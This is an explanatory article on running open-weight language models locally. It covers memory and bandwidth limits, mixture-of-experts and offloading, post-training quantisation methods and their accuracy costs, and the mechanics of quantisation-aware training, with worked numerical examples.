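# Quantisation-aware training and small open-weight models as an alternative to large hosted models

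## What decides whether a language model can run on a personal computer?

A large language model is a program that continues text one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text (a word or part of one). The model computes which token is likely to come next, adds one, and starts again with the longer text. The computation passes through a stack of layers, and most of the work in each layer is multiplying by learned numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets these numbers once and is very expensive. Inference means running the finished model to get answers.

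Most people use hosted models such as ChatGPT or Claude, which run on the provider's machines and answer over the internet. The developer of an open-weight model instead publishes the weights, so that anyone may download the model and run it. Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen are well-known families of open-weight models. Whether an open-weight model will run on a particular computer depends mostly on how much memory the computer has and how fast the processor can read it.

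### Fitting the weights into memory

The size of the weights follows from a single multiplication:

bytes of weights = parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

Developers usually publish weights at 16 bits, or two bytes, each, so a model takes up 2 GB for every billion parameters. Gemma 3 27B, which Google released in March 2025, has 27 billion parameters and takes up 54 GB. The RTX 3090, a high-end gaming card from 2020 that many hobbyists still use, has 24 GB of memory, less than half the model's size.

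Quantisation means storing each weight with fewer bits, by rounding it to one of a small set of values. At exactly 4 bits per weight, the same model would take 13.5 GB. Yvinec and Culliton (2025), in *Gemma 3 QAT Models*, give 14.1 GB for Google's 4-bit version, which Google trained further to account for the rounding. That is about 4.2 bits per weight, because low-bit formats also store scale factors alongside the rounded values. The model fits on the gaming card with nearly 10 GB to spare. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model shrinks from 24 GB to 6.6 GB, small enough for a laptop graphics chip with 8 GB.

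The spare room matters, because the weights are not all that memory has to hold. While a model runs, the computer also keeps a KV cache, the working memory that holds the conversation so far. For every token it has seen, each layer stores some numbers that later tokens will consult, so the cache grows in step with the text:

bytes of KV cache = layers × numbers stored per layer per token × tokens × bytes per number

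The cache's size depends heavily on the model's design. GLM-5.3, a very large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, has 78 layers and stores 576 numbers per token in each. For a conversation of 131,072 tokens (a few hundred pages), at two bytes a number, the formula gives 11.8 GB. JustVugg's *colibri*, the documentation of a program for running large models at home, reports a measured 11.9 GB. The cache is this small because GLM's designers compress it. JustVugg puts the uncompressed equivalent at 32,768 numbers per token in each layer, which would take about 670 GB for the same conversation. A model that fits comfortably in memory at the start of a conversation can therefore run out partway through a long one. Published memory tables don't show this because they usually count only the weights.

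### The speed limit

A model can fit in memory and still be too slow to use. In a dense model, which uses all of its parameters for every token, the processor has to read every weight from memory each time it produces a token. Hence an upper limit:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of weights read per token

Bandwidth is the rate at which the processor can read memory. The RTX 3090 reads over 384 data lines at 19.5 gigabits per second each, or 936 GB per second in total. For the 14.1 GB version of Gemma 3 27B, the maximum speed is therefore 936 ÷ 14.1, or about 66 tokens per second. Apple's M5 laptop chip, released in October 2025, reads memory at 153 GB per second, so it can run the same model at 11 tokens per second at most. That is faster than most people read, but slow for a model that writes thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers.

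Quantisation helps a model fit in memory and also raises the limit on its generation speed. Cutting the bits per weight to a quarter cuts the bytes read per token to a quarter, so the limit rises fourfold.

Real programs can come close to the limit. The programmer Andrew Chan ran Mistral 7B, a dense model with 7 billion parameters, at 16 bits per parameter, which makes about 14 GB of weights. Two programs reached 61 and 66 tokens per second on the graphics card, so the card was reading around 900 GB of weights per second, close to what the memory of a top gaming card can deliver. A third program reached only 26 on the same card, so getting near the limit also takes good software. On the machine's main processor, which reads from ordinary RAM, the best speed was 8.7 tokens per second.

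The limit applies when each pass over the weights yields one token, but a single pass can handle more. A computer can process hundreds of prompt tokens in one pass because it already knows them all, which is why models take in text far faster than they produce it. Providers of hosted models use batching, which serves many users' requests in one pass. A single user at home can try speculative decoding, in which a small draft model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass. Google supplies such draft models with its Gemma 4 family and promises much faster output with no loss of quality, but the gain is less dependable in tests. JustVugg measured an increase from roughly 102 to 118 tokens per second with Alibaba's Qwen 3.6, while tests of its successor, Qwen 4, on an RTX 3090 found that drafting slightly slowed output.

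### Mixture-of-experts models

If the number of bytes read per token sets the speed, a model that reads fewer of its weights for each token will run faster. A mixture-of-experts model does this by splitting a large part of each layer into many small networks, called experts. A router in the layer picks a few experts for each token, and the model doesn't read the weights of the others for that token.

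Gemma 4 comes in a dense version with 31 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts version with 26 billion, of which it uses about 4 billion per token. Speed depends on the parameters used per token. At 4 bits per parameter, the dense model reads 15.5 GB per token and the mixture-of-experts model about 2 GB, so the M5 laptop can generate at most 10 tokens per second with the first and 77 with the second. The two models need similar amounts of memory, however. As Google's documentation explains, the model may use any expert for any token, so all 26 billion parameters have to be loaded for it to run at full speed.

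With so few bytes to read, the arithmetic, the KV cache and the choice of experts start to take up most of the time. Qwen 4 35B-A3B, which Alibaba released on 3 December 2026, has 35 billion parameters in its main part and uses about 3 billion per token. Mark Bartlett tested a version of it the next day for InsiderLLM's *Qwen 4 35B-A3B Is Here*. In that version, the main part is a 23.7 GB file, and 3 billion active parameters take up roughly 2 GB. An RTX 3090 could in principle read those 2 GB 460 times a second, but Bartlett measured 127 tokens per second. That is only about a quarter of the theoretical limit, but three times what any dense model with a file of that size could reach on the card.

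### Keeping part of the model outside fast memory

A graphics card with 24 GB often sits in a computer with 32 or 64 GB of ordinary RAM and a solid-state drive (SSD) of a terabyte or more. Programs for running models at home can leave some of the weights in these slower places, a practice known as offloading. The time per token is then at least the sum of two terms:

seconds per token ≥ (bytes read from fast memory ÷ its bandwidth) + (bytes read from slow memory ÷ its bandwidth)

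When part of a model sits in slower memory, reading that part soon accounts for most of the time per token. If a quarter of the 14.1 GB Gemma model is in desktop RAM with a bandwidth of 96 GB per second, a typical figure for current machines, that quarter takes 37 milliseconds per token, while the three quarters on the RTX 3090 take 11. The maximum speed falls from 66 tokens per second to 21. If the whole model were read from a good SSD, at perhaps 7 GB per second, each token would take two seconds.

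Offloading a dense model is therefore a poor choice. Offloading works much better for weights that the computer seldom reads, and Qwen 4 has a great many of these. The "35B" in its name leaves out a lookup table of 20.5 billion further parameters; Qwen, Alibaba's model team, lists 57 billion in total, including a small module for drafting tokens. Kellogg (2026), in *Qwen4's 35B is really about 55B*, explains how the table works. If the text so far ends in "New York City", the program takes the last two tokens ("York City") and the last three ("New York City"), and computes eight row numbers from each group. It fetches those sixteen rows, each a list of 128 learned numbers, and the model's second layer mixes them into its computation.

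For each token, the program reads sixteen rows of 128 numbers from a table that takes about 41 GB at 16 bits. At two bytes per number, that is 4 KiB per token, or about half a megabyte per second at 127 tokens per second, which any SSD can supply. The row numbers depend only on the text, so the program can start fetching the rows while the graphics card is still computing the first layer.

Bartlett's measurements support this. The RTX 3090 generated 126.6 tokens per second with the table in ordinary RAM and 123.5 with it on the SSD. Using the SSD slowed prompt reading by 22%, from 4,614 to 3,585 tokens per second. With the table and all the experts in RAM, generation dropped much further, to 41.6 tokens per second, but the card needed only 3.5 GiB of its memory instead of 22.3. The smaller RTX 3060, which has 12 GB, generated 33.7 tokens per second with some of the experts on the card and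 the rest in RAM. That speed is usable for most purposes, and the card's memory is only half the size of the model.

So in practice, Qwen 4 needs enough memory for its main part. *Qwen4 35B-A3B*, a guide from Unsloth, which publishes compressed versions of open-weight models, puts this at 20.5 to 24.7 GB for the 4-bit versions with the table on disk, before the KV cache. A 24 GB card is just about enough.

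Kellogg describes an experiment by the Chinese company DeepSeek on Engram, the earlier design that Qwen's table resembles. Researchers switched off the lookup in a trained model and reran the same tests. The model's score fell by 56 to 71% on factual recall but only 7 to 19% on reading comprehension. The test probably overstates the table's importance, because a model trained without one would have learned some of those facts elsewhere. Still, the result suggests that much of a model's factual knowledge can be kept in cheap storage.

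### Streaming experts from disk

Colibrì, a program described in JustVugg's documentation, uses offloading to run a much larger model on a computer with 25 GB of RAM. The model, GLM-5.2, is a mixture-of-experts model with 744 billion parameters. The 1.5 TB in the title of Ferreira's (2026) *Colibrì proof-of-concept gains frontier-level 1.5-TB AI model* is its approximate size at 16 bits, but Colibrì runs a 4-bit conversion about a quarter as large.

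Its developer, who posts on the forum Hacker News as vforno, explained the arithmetic in the original announcement, *Show HN*. GLM-5.2 uses about 40 billion parameters per token. About 17 billion of them are the same for every token and stay in RAM, where they take up 9.9 GB at 4 bits. The experts total about 370 GB and stay on the SSD. The model has 75 layers with 256 experts each, and one expert is about 19 MB. The router picks 8 experts per layer, so each token needs 75 × 8 × 19 MB, or 11.4 GB, of experts. That is nearly three million times what Qwen 4 fetches from its table.

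Ferreira reports that the developer's drive delivered about 1 GB per second, so the formula predicts about 11 seconds per token, or 0.09 tokens per second. The measured speed was 0.05 to 0.1 tokens per second. At that speed, a 200-token answer, a fairly long paragraph, takes about half an hour to an hour. Real-time use requires 20 to 30 tokens per second, according to Ferreira, which is hundreds of times faster.

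Spare memory helps because a program can keep recently used experts in RAM instead of reading them from the drive again. On a 128 GB machine with AMD's Ryzen AI Max+ 395 chip, JustVugg lists 1.83 tokens per second once this cache has filled. Sleeping Robots' *Running a 744B Model on Strix Halo with Colibri* reports only about 0.3 tokens per second at the start of a separate test on the same type of machine. A machine with six RTX 5090 cards and enough memory to hold every expert reached about 9.

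JustVugg also publishes results for many models on one desktop computer with a 24 GB workstation graphics card, 62 GB of RAM and two SSDs. Four of these results show what happens as the model files outgrow each kind of memory in turn.

| Model | File size | Where the weights sit | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | 22 GB | graphics card | 105 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash-Next | 68 GB | card and RAM | 51 |
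| GLM-5.3-Flash | 95 GB | card, RAM and SSD | 5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 202 GB | mostly SSD | 0.6 |

Placement doesn't explain all of the drop, because GLM-5.2 also uses more than ten times as many parameters per token as Qwen 3.6. The three larger files are also compressed to around 2 bits per weight instead of 4. But the tenfold drop between the second and third rows occurs just where the file becomes too large for the card's memory and the RAM combined.

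A faster drive does not always fix slow generation. Stevens (2026), in *A 150B MoE on a Developer Laptop*, streamed a 150-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model from the SSD of an ordinary laptop with no usable graphics chip. Reading weights from the drive took less than 11 seconds over a 200-token answer, so even an infinitely fast drive would have saved at most about a twentieth of a second per token.

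Whether very slow generation is useful depends on the job. One commenter under vforno's announcement was happy to leave a model working overnight at one token per second, but thought 0.05 to 0.1 was too slow for most things. At one token per second, a model generates 28,800 tokens in eight hours, enough for a substantial piece of code. At 0.1, it generates 2,880, and a model that reasons at length could use them all up before it reaches an answer.

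## What does a finished model lose when its weights are rounded?

Anyone can round the weights of an open-weight model once its developer has finished training it. This is called post-training quantisation, and it takes very little computation compared with training. How much the model loses depends on how many bits each weight keeps, the rounding method, and the task.

### Rounding a group of weights

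The program first divides each layer's weights into small groups. Every group gets its own scale, which is the distance between neighbouring values on the grid that its weights will be rounded to. With b bits, a whole number can run from −2^(b−1) to 2^(b−1) − 1, so from −8 to 7 at 4 bits and from −2 to 1 at 2 bits. The calculation is then:

scale = largest weight in the group (ignoring its sign) ÷ 2^(b−1)

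integer = weight ÷ scale, rounded to the nearest whole number in the range

restored weight = integer × scale

The file keeps the integers and the scale but not the original weights. When the model runs, the processor multiplies each integer by its scale to get an approximate weight back.

In a group of six weights where the largest in magnitude is −0.80, the scale is 0.80 ÷ 8 = 0.1 at 4 bits and 0.80 ÷ 2 = 0.4 at 2 bits.

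| Weight | 4-bit integer | Restored | Error | 2-bit integer | Restored | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.23 | 2 | 0.2 | −0.03 | 1 | 0.4 | +0.17 |
| −0.80 | −8 | −0.8 | 0 | −2 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 0.07 | 1 | 0.1 | +0.03 | 0 | 0 | −0.07 |
| 0.41 | 4 | 0.4 | −0.01 | 1 | 0.4 | −0.01 |
| −0.36 | −4 | −0.4 | −0.04 | −1 | −0.4 | −0.04 |
| 0.58 | 6 | 0.6 | +0.02 | 1 | 0.4 | −0.18 |

The average error is 0.022 at 4 bits, about 5% of the average size of a weight. At 2 bits it is 0.078, or 19%, and three different weights (0.23, 0.41 and 0.58) all become 0.4. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) gives the general rule that each bit removed roughly quadruples the average squared error. Going from 4 bits to 2 should therefore multiply the squared error by about 16, and in this example it rises by a factor of 17.

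A 5% error in each weight does less harm than you might expect, because each output of a layer is a sum over thousands of weights, and the positive and negative errors partly cancel.

The scales take up space too. Q4_0 is a simple 4-bit format from llama.cpp, a free program that many people use to run models at home. It stores one scale for every 32 weights. According to Modular's *Q4_0Encoding* documentation, each group takes 18 bytes, with 16 for the weights and 2 for the scale, which works out to 4.5 bits per weight. Groups of 128 weights would take 4.125 bits per weight, but each scale would then have to suit four times as many weights.

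Newer llama.cpp formats, the K-quants, also round the scales and keep some parts of the model at higher precision. The numbers in their names understate how many bits they use per weight. According to the documentation for llama.cpp's *quantize* tool, Llama 3.1 8B takes 4.89 bits per weight in the popular Q4_K_M format, 4.30 in Q3_K_L and 3.16 in Q2_K. The "3-bit" Q3_K_L is slightly larger per weight than Google's 4-bit version of Gemma 3 27B, which takes about 4.2 bits.

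### How outliers spoil a group

The largest weight in a group sets the scale for all the others. If the −0.80 in the example were −3.20, the 4-bit scale would rise from 0.1 to 0.4, and the other five weights would lose two bits of precision, rounding to the same values they had at 2 bits. Small groups limit this loss, because an outlier in Q4_0 affects only 31 other weights.

Outliers can also fall outside the grid, because the integers include one more negative value than positive. If every sign in the example were reversed, the 2-bit grid would stop at +0.4 and the weight of +0.80 would be halved. Letting the scale be negative flips the grid to fix this, and adds no overhead. Colbert, Dash and colleagues at the chip maker AMD tested this on a 2-bit version of Llama 3 8B in *Signed Symmetric Quantization for Few-Bit Integers* (2026). Average accuracy was 65.4% when all scales were positive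 and 75.1% when the program chose the sign that gave each group the smaller error. Some llama.cpp formats already use a similar rule.

### GPTQ, AWQ and their successors

Rounding each weight to the nearest grid value keeps the weights as close as possible to the originals. But the next layer receives the sum of weights multiplied by activations, and a different rounding can preserve that sum better. GPTQ (2022) and AWQ (2023) therefore run sample text, called calibration data, through the model to measure its activations.

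GPTQ rounds the weights in order and adjusts the remaining ones to make up for the errors so far. Suppose that two weights from the example, 0.23 and −0.36, always multiply the same activation. Together they contribute −0.13 times that activation. Rounding each to the nearest value gives 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2, which is off by 0.07. GPTQ rounds 0.23 to 0.2, then adds the missing 0.03 to the other weight, which becomes −0.33 and rounds to −0.3. The sum is then −0.1, which is off by only 0.03. The second weight ends up further from its original value, but the layer's output is closer. Real activations are only partly correlated, so GPTQ uses the calibration data to work out how much of each error to pass on.

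An error in a weight affects the output in proportion to the activation that the weight multiplies, and in most models a few channels carry much larger activations than the rest. AWQ multiplies the weights in those channels by some factor before rounding them and divides the activations by the same factor, which leaves the product unchanged. Doubling a weight before rounding halves the largest possible error, from 0.05 to 0.025 on the example's 4-bit grid, as long as the doubled weight does not raise the scale of its group.

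Both methods are still widely used, and newer work such as *ADMM-Q* (2026) still compares its results with theirs. People running models at home in 2026 usually choose a K-quant made with an importance matrix, a file that records from sample text which weights matter most. The llama.cpp documentation calls using an importance matrix "highly recommended". Qronos extends GPTQ by correcting for errors from earlier layers, while QuaRot and SpinQuant multiply the weights by a rotation matrix, which spreads each outlier over many weights.

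Even the better recent methods do well at 4 bits but poorly at 2, according to *CAT-Q* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on converting finished models to ternary weights. Group size makes a very large difference at 2 bits. *Optimal Post-Training Quantization Scales and Where to Find Them* (2026) reports tests of AWQ with a single scale for each whole channel, a much larger group than 32 weights. The tests measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is guessing among. On three Llama 3 models, perplexity was between 7 and 12 at 4 bits, and between 800,000 and 2 million at 2 bits. Llama 3's vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so the 2-bit models predicted text worse than random guessing would.

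Specialised 2-bit methods avoid this collapse, but they save less memory than storing every weight in 2 bits would. *Beyond 4 bits* (2026) reports that VPTQ, which replaces short runs of weights with entries from a shared table, uses 2.09 to 2.27 bits per weight. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the 2-bit formats cut the memory for weights by a factor of 3.2 to 4.2 instead of 8, partly because they usually leave the model's vocabulary tables at 16 bits.

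### Losses on standard tests

*BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report* (Ma, Wang et al., 2025) reports how 4-bit rounding affected Qwen2.5 1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, on three common benchmarks, each scored out of 100.

| Test | 16 bits | GPTQ, 4 bits | AWQ, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge questions) | 60.25 | 58.06 | 57.43 |
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 56.79 | 50.57 | 50.64 |
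| IFEval (following instructions) | 50.12 | 47.84 | 45.44 |
| Average | 55.72 | 52.15 | 51.17 |

The average score fell by 3.6 points with GPTQ and 4.6 with AWQ, and the maths score fell by about 6 points, or more than a tenth. The Microsoft team ran this comparison to show the advantages of its own low-bit model, so it had no reason to pick a model that quantises well. Still, losses are also larger in small models in other tests.

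Llama 3.1 8B held up better in Kurt's tests of llama.cpp formats. Its average over five benchmarks was 69.47 at 16 bits, 68.78 in Q3_K_L and 65.49 in Q3_K_S, the smallest format Kurt tried, at 3.64 bits per weight. The loss varied widely between tasks. In Q3_K_S the model lost 9.3 points on GSM8K's maths problems but only 0.6 on HellaSwag, which asks for the most likely ending to a short passage. Rounding errors can do more damage in a maths solution because it takes several steps and one wrong step can spoil the answer, while a multiple-choice question takes a single choice.

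### Long reasoning

Reasoning models should be especially sensitive to rounding because they generate thousands of tokens of working. Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026), in *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, tested five such models at Meta. At 4 bits, GPTQ and AWQ largely preserved their accuracy. At 3 bits, the score of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, fell from 85.6% to 47.0% with AWQ and to 71.6% with GPTQ. Larger models were more robust, and one with 14 billion parameters lost 4 points on average with 3-bit AWQ.

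The small model's average working on MATH-500 also grew from 5,200 to 23,400 tokens, which outweighs the speed gain from smaller weights. A 3-bit model reads three quarters as many bytes per token as a 4-bit one, but if it writes 4.5 times as many tokens, the answer takes more than three times as long.

Lotfi and colleagues sorted the wrong answers by cause. At 16 bits, the model made 72 errors on 500 problems, and in 19 of them it reached the right answer in its working and then abandoned it. With 3-bit AWQ it made 265 errors, 139 of this kind. Rounding changed the model's predictions most at points where the next word was already uncertain, and there the model more often produced words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which open a new line of argument. Making about fifty such words less likely shortened the working by 12 to 23% on average, with accuracy mostly unchanged or better. So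 the rounded model could still solve at least some of the problems it lost to rounding.

### Code and agents

Coding agents can run their programs and correct them, which might make up for some of the errors that rounding introduces. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues (2026) compared 16-bit and 4-bit versions of four coding models on 115 competition problems and found no statistically significant loss. The problems were very hard for these models, which weakens this evidence. The best model, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, solved 13.9% at 16 bits and about 11% at 4 bits, but the test was too small to confirm this loss of roughly a fifth. Scores fell at 4 bits in all six comparisons involving Qwen models and rose in the two involving Mistral's Devstral.

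Rounding the weights could change how a model reached its answers even when its score hardly changed. At 16 bits, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 17 problems without running any code and 10 after running code. With AWQ, it solved none without running code and 25 after running it.

Rounding a model's weights can make it worse at using tools while barely changing its benchmark score. In τ²-bench, an agent has to solve a simulated customer's problem by calling tools, such as a program that looks up an account. Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* that Gemma 4 31B completed 66.7% of telecom tasks at 16 bits and 65.4% with 4-bit AWQ. In the same conversations, the share of its tool calls that named a tool it did not have rose from 19.5% to 38.3%. The benchmark ends a conversation only after ten failed calls, so the agent usually had a chance to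 recover. When the researchers counted only tasks completed with at most two failed calls, the gap between the two versions grew from 1.3 points to 16.7.

Almost all of the wrong tool names were ones that the 16-bit model also used, so rounding had made an existing mistake more frequent. Qwen 3.6 27B rarely made this mistake at either 16 bits (0.38% of its calls) or 4 bits (0.47%). Jang and colleagues found a significant rise in errors in only two of ten combinations of model and task, and at 8 bits the telecom error rates did not change. For a user whose tools do something irreversible, such as deleting files, the error rate matters more than the score, because that user has less room for error than the benchmark allows.

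Other agent tests gave mixed results. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) reports that Dong and colleagues found 4-bit rounding lowered performance by 1 to 3% on planning and tool use but by 10 to 15% on real-world applications. *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs* (2026) compares 8-bit and 4-bit models on twenty tasks in which a tool temporarily fails. For one Qwen model, the 8-bit version scored anywhere from 50 points lower to 35 points higher than the 4-bit version, depending on the wording of the prompt, which is a reason to distrust small tests of this kind.

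### Languages other than English

Averages over English tests also miss losses in other languages. In *The Multilingual Quantization Tax*, Soualhi (2026) gave exam questions in eight languages to the smallest Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 models. The 4-bit version of Gemma 4 E4B lost 4.3 points in English and 11.4 in Arabic. Qwen 3.5 4B lost nothing in English, 2.7 points in Arabic and 7.0 in Swahili, so the loss in each language depends on the model. Across all languages, scores fell about twice as much in physics and chemistry as in law and psychology. These figures probably overstate the loss in normal use, because Soualhi switched off the models' reasoning and used a 4-bit format that needs no calibration data.

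The differences between languages grow below 4 bits. In *Language-Conditional Dequantization*, Thomas (2026) rounded models with under 4 billion parameters to 3 bits with GPTQ and found that perplexity worsened two to four times as much in other languages as in English. *The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation* (2025) compared translations by Llama 3.1 8B in two llama.cpp formats. Going from Q4_K_M to Q2_K lowered the quality score from 77.2 to 73.8 for English to French and from 75.1 to 44.9 for English to Bengali. Translation from Bengali into English did not get worse, which suggests that rounding damaged the model's ability to write Bengali rather than its ability to read it.

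Most calibration data is in English, which may explain part of this. *Calibrating Beyond English* (2026) reports that the choice of calibration language affects how well a 4-bit multilingual model keeps its performance. But Borgersen and Goodwin (2025), in *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance*, made K-quants of Llama 3.3 70B with importance matrices in English, Norwegian and Malayalam, and found no significant differences when they tested the models in English and Norwegian. Their model was about twenty times the size of those in Thomas's study, and Norwegian is a much easier case than Bengali, so the results need not conflict.

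### Why heavily trained models may lose more

Small models now go through far more training per parameter than they once did, and this may make them harder to compress. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained models with 30 to 220 million parameters on between 1.5 and 26 billion tokens, then rounded them with GPTQ. They measured the rise in loss, which is the model's average error in predicting the next token, and fitted this formula:

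rise in loss = C × (D^a ÷ N^b) × e^(−P/c)

Here D is the number of training tokens, N the number of parameters and P the bits per weight after rounding, while C, a, b and c are fitted constants. Because a and b are nearly equal, the damage depends mainly on D ÷ N, the number of training tokens per parameter. Past some point, training a model of fixed size for longer adds more rounding damage than it removes error, so the quantised model gets worse. The suggested explanation is that longer training packs more information into each weight, so the same small change destroys more of it.

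Compute-efficient training uses about 20 tokens per parameter. Kumar and colleagues put the figure for Llama 3 8B at about 2,000. Qwen2.5 1.5B, the model in Microsoft's test, was trained on 18 trillion tokens, or 12,000 per parameter.

Ouyang and colleagues (2024) reached the same conclusion in *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* from over 1,500 quantised versions of the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters. In their fitted formula, doubling the training tokens increases the damage by 44%, and going from 4 bits to 3 multiplies it by almost five. They predicted severe losses for future models at 2 and 3 bits.

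The Pythia formula predicts the size of the effect poorly for newer models. For an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 16 trillion tokens, roughly like Llama 3 8B, it predicts that 4-bit rounding will raise perplexity by about 50%. Kurt measured a 9% rise for Llama 3.1 8B in a format that averages 4.0 bits per weight.

The cause is also in dispute. Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (2025), rounded hundreds of intermediate versions of open models with up to 32 billion parameters, saved during training. One of these models, the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3, trained for about 10 trillion tokens at a constant learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. The damage from rounding hardly changed over most of that time, then rose sharply when the developers lowered the learning rate at the end, as is normal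 practice. The researchers also trained their own 160-million-parameter models on 10 to 100 billion tokens, lowering the rate at different points, and the final damage was about the same each time. In Kumar's experiments, the learning rate fell gradually over the whole run. When Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues repeated them with a constant rate and a late drop, the damage grew much more slowly with extra data or not at all.

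This matters more to developers than to users, who get the finished model after the learning rate has fallen, whatever the cause of its fragility. Developers can keep the rate higher or average the weights of several versions of the model. The released SmolLM3 is an average of two versions, and it lost less from 3-bit rounding than either did alone.

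## How does quantisation-aware training work?

The methods in the previous section take a finished model and look for the least harmful way to round its weights. In quantisation-aware training (QAT), the developer instead continues training the model while simulating the rounding, so that the model learns weights that still work at low precision.

### One training step

Ordinary training repeats a cycle. A program runs the model on some text and computes the loss. It then calculates the gradient, which is how much the loss would change if each weight rose slightly. Finally, it moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

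QAT keeps two versions of each weight. The latent weight is an ordinary high-precision number. The program rounds it afresh at every step, and the model runs only on the rounded version. For a latent weight w, a scale s and a grid of whole numbers from n to p (−8 to 7 at 4 bits), Nagel, Fournarakis and colleagues (2022), in *Overcoming Oscillations in Quantization-Aware Training*, give the calculation that most QAT methods share:

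rounded weight = s × round(w ÷ s), with the whole number limited to the range n to p

loss = the model's error when it runs on the rounded weights

gradient for w ≈ gradient for the rounded weight, or 0 if w ÷ s lies outside the range

new w = w − learning rate × gradient for w

The third line is the straight-through estimator. Without it, training would stall because the gradient of rounding is zero almost everywhere. For example, if a latent weight moves from 0.21 to 0.22 on a grid with steps of 0.1, the rounded weight stays at 0.2 and the loss doesn't change. The estimator computes gradients as if rounding changed nothing, so the latent weight gets the same gradient as the rounded weight.

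The rounded weights take only values that the low-bit format allows, but the program still multiplies them as 16-bit numbers. *QATFactory* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this to train models for NVFP4, NVIDIA's 4-bit format, on H100 chips, which have no circuits for it. When training ends, the developer rounds the latent weights one last time, publishes the integers and scales, and can discard the latent weights. The resulting file is no larger or slower to run than any other in the same format.

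### Two weights over six steps

The GPTQ example in the previous section used two weights, 0.23 and −0.36, that always multiply the same activation. Suppose the activation is 1 and the correct output is −0.13, which the unrounded weights produce exactly. The loss is half the squared error, so the gradient for each rounded weight is the output minus the correct output. With a scale of 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.1, training goes as follows.

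| Step | Latent weights | Rounded weights | Output | Gradient | Change to each latent weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.230, −0.360 | 0.2, −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.07 | +0.007 |
| 2 | 0.237, −0.353 | 0.2, −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.07 | +0.007 |
| 3 | 0.244, −0.346 | 0.2, −0.3 | −0.1 | +0.03 | −0.003 |
| 4 | 0.241, −0.349 | 0.2, −0.3 | −0.1 | +0.03 | −0.003 |
| 5 | 0.238, −0.352 | 0.2, −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.07 | +0.007 |
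| 6 | 0.245, −0.345 | 0.2, −0.3 | −0.1 | +0.03 | −0.003 |

The first update changes neither the rounded weights nor the loss. The second moves the latent weight of −0.36 past −0.35, so it rounds to −0.3 instead of −0.4, and the output error falls from 0.07 to 0.03. GPTQ arrived at the same pair of rounded weights, but it corrects errors only within a layer. QAT minimises the loss of the whole model, so it can also compensate for an error in one layer by changing weights in another.

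### Where the estimator misleads

At step 5 the second weight goes back to −0.4. The ideal value is −0.33, which isn't on the grid. At −0.3 the output is slightly too high, so the gradient keeps moving the latent weight down until it crosses the boundary again. If the run continued, the weight would spend about 70% of steps at −0.3 and 30% at −0.4. If the developer stopped training while it was at −0.4, the published model would have the worse value.

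Lowering the learning rate doesn't solve this. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Shadow Weights*, derive a limit on how much the loss can change when weights jump to a neighbouring grid value. In this example, the limit is exact for a single jump along the gradient:

change in loss = −(scale × size of gradient) + ½ × curvature × scale²

The curvature (how quickly the gradient changes) is 1 here. Going from −0.4 to −0.3 changes the loss by −0.1 × 0.07 + 0.005 = −0.002, an improvement. Going back changes it by −0.1 × 0.03 + 0.005 = +0.002, so the loss rises even though the weight moved in the direction the gradient indicated. A lower learning rate makes these jumps rarer but no smaller, whereas in ordinary training a small enough step always lowers the loss.

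Nagel and colleagues found these oscillations in a real network, an image classifier with 3-bit weights. Near the end of training, many weights were still flipping between two grid values. Choosing the better value for each of these weights by a separate search raised accuracy from 69.5% to 70.1%, and freezing them during training raised it to 70.3%. The loss from oscillation was fairly small once they had corrected a much larger side effect on batch normalisation, which large language models generally don't use.

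Researchers often call the estimator's gradient biased, because the program measures it at the rounded weights and applies it to the latent ones. In step 1 the latent weights already gave the correct output, so their own gradient was zero, but the estimator moved them anyway. In *QUASAR*, Counathe, Athiwaratkun and colleagues (2026) argue that this mismatch is why QAT ends with a higher loss than full-precision training on the same data. Nagel and colleagues doubt that "biased" is the right word, since the rounded weight oscillates around the best value instead of converging to a wrong one. In the example, the output does average −0.13 over time, but a published model needs one fixed value for each weight, so a correct average is of little use.

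### Why the weights come to tolerate rounding

Despite these faults, QAT recovers a good part of what rounding loses, and the mismatch between the two sets of weights seems to be the reason. Li, Ma and Cui (2026), in *Understanding Quantization-Aware Training*, picture the loss around a trained model as a valley with a flat floor and steep sides. A version with a single weight shows the idea. Suppose that every value between −0.06 and 0.06 is equally good, and that beyond this the loss is

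loss = (m ÷ 2) × (distance outside the flat range)²

where m sets how steep the sides are. Ordinary training has left the weight at 0.055. The gradient there is zero, so more ordinary training will never move it. On a grid with steps of 0.1, however, it rounds to 0.1, which is on the steep side, where the gradient is 0.04 × m. The estimator applies this gradient to the latent weight, which soon falls below 0.05 and rounds to 0. There the loss and the gradient are both zero, so the weight stays put.

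Li and colleagues used small image classifiers to test whether QAT helps only by adding training steps. They trained one copy of a network with QAT for the last 20 of its 200 passes over the data. They trained another copy normally for all 200 passes and then quantised it with a post-training method. QAT gave better results, most clearly at the lowest bit widths. For language models, they report only one run, on a model with 213 million parameters, which fits the theory but is a weak test of it.

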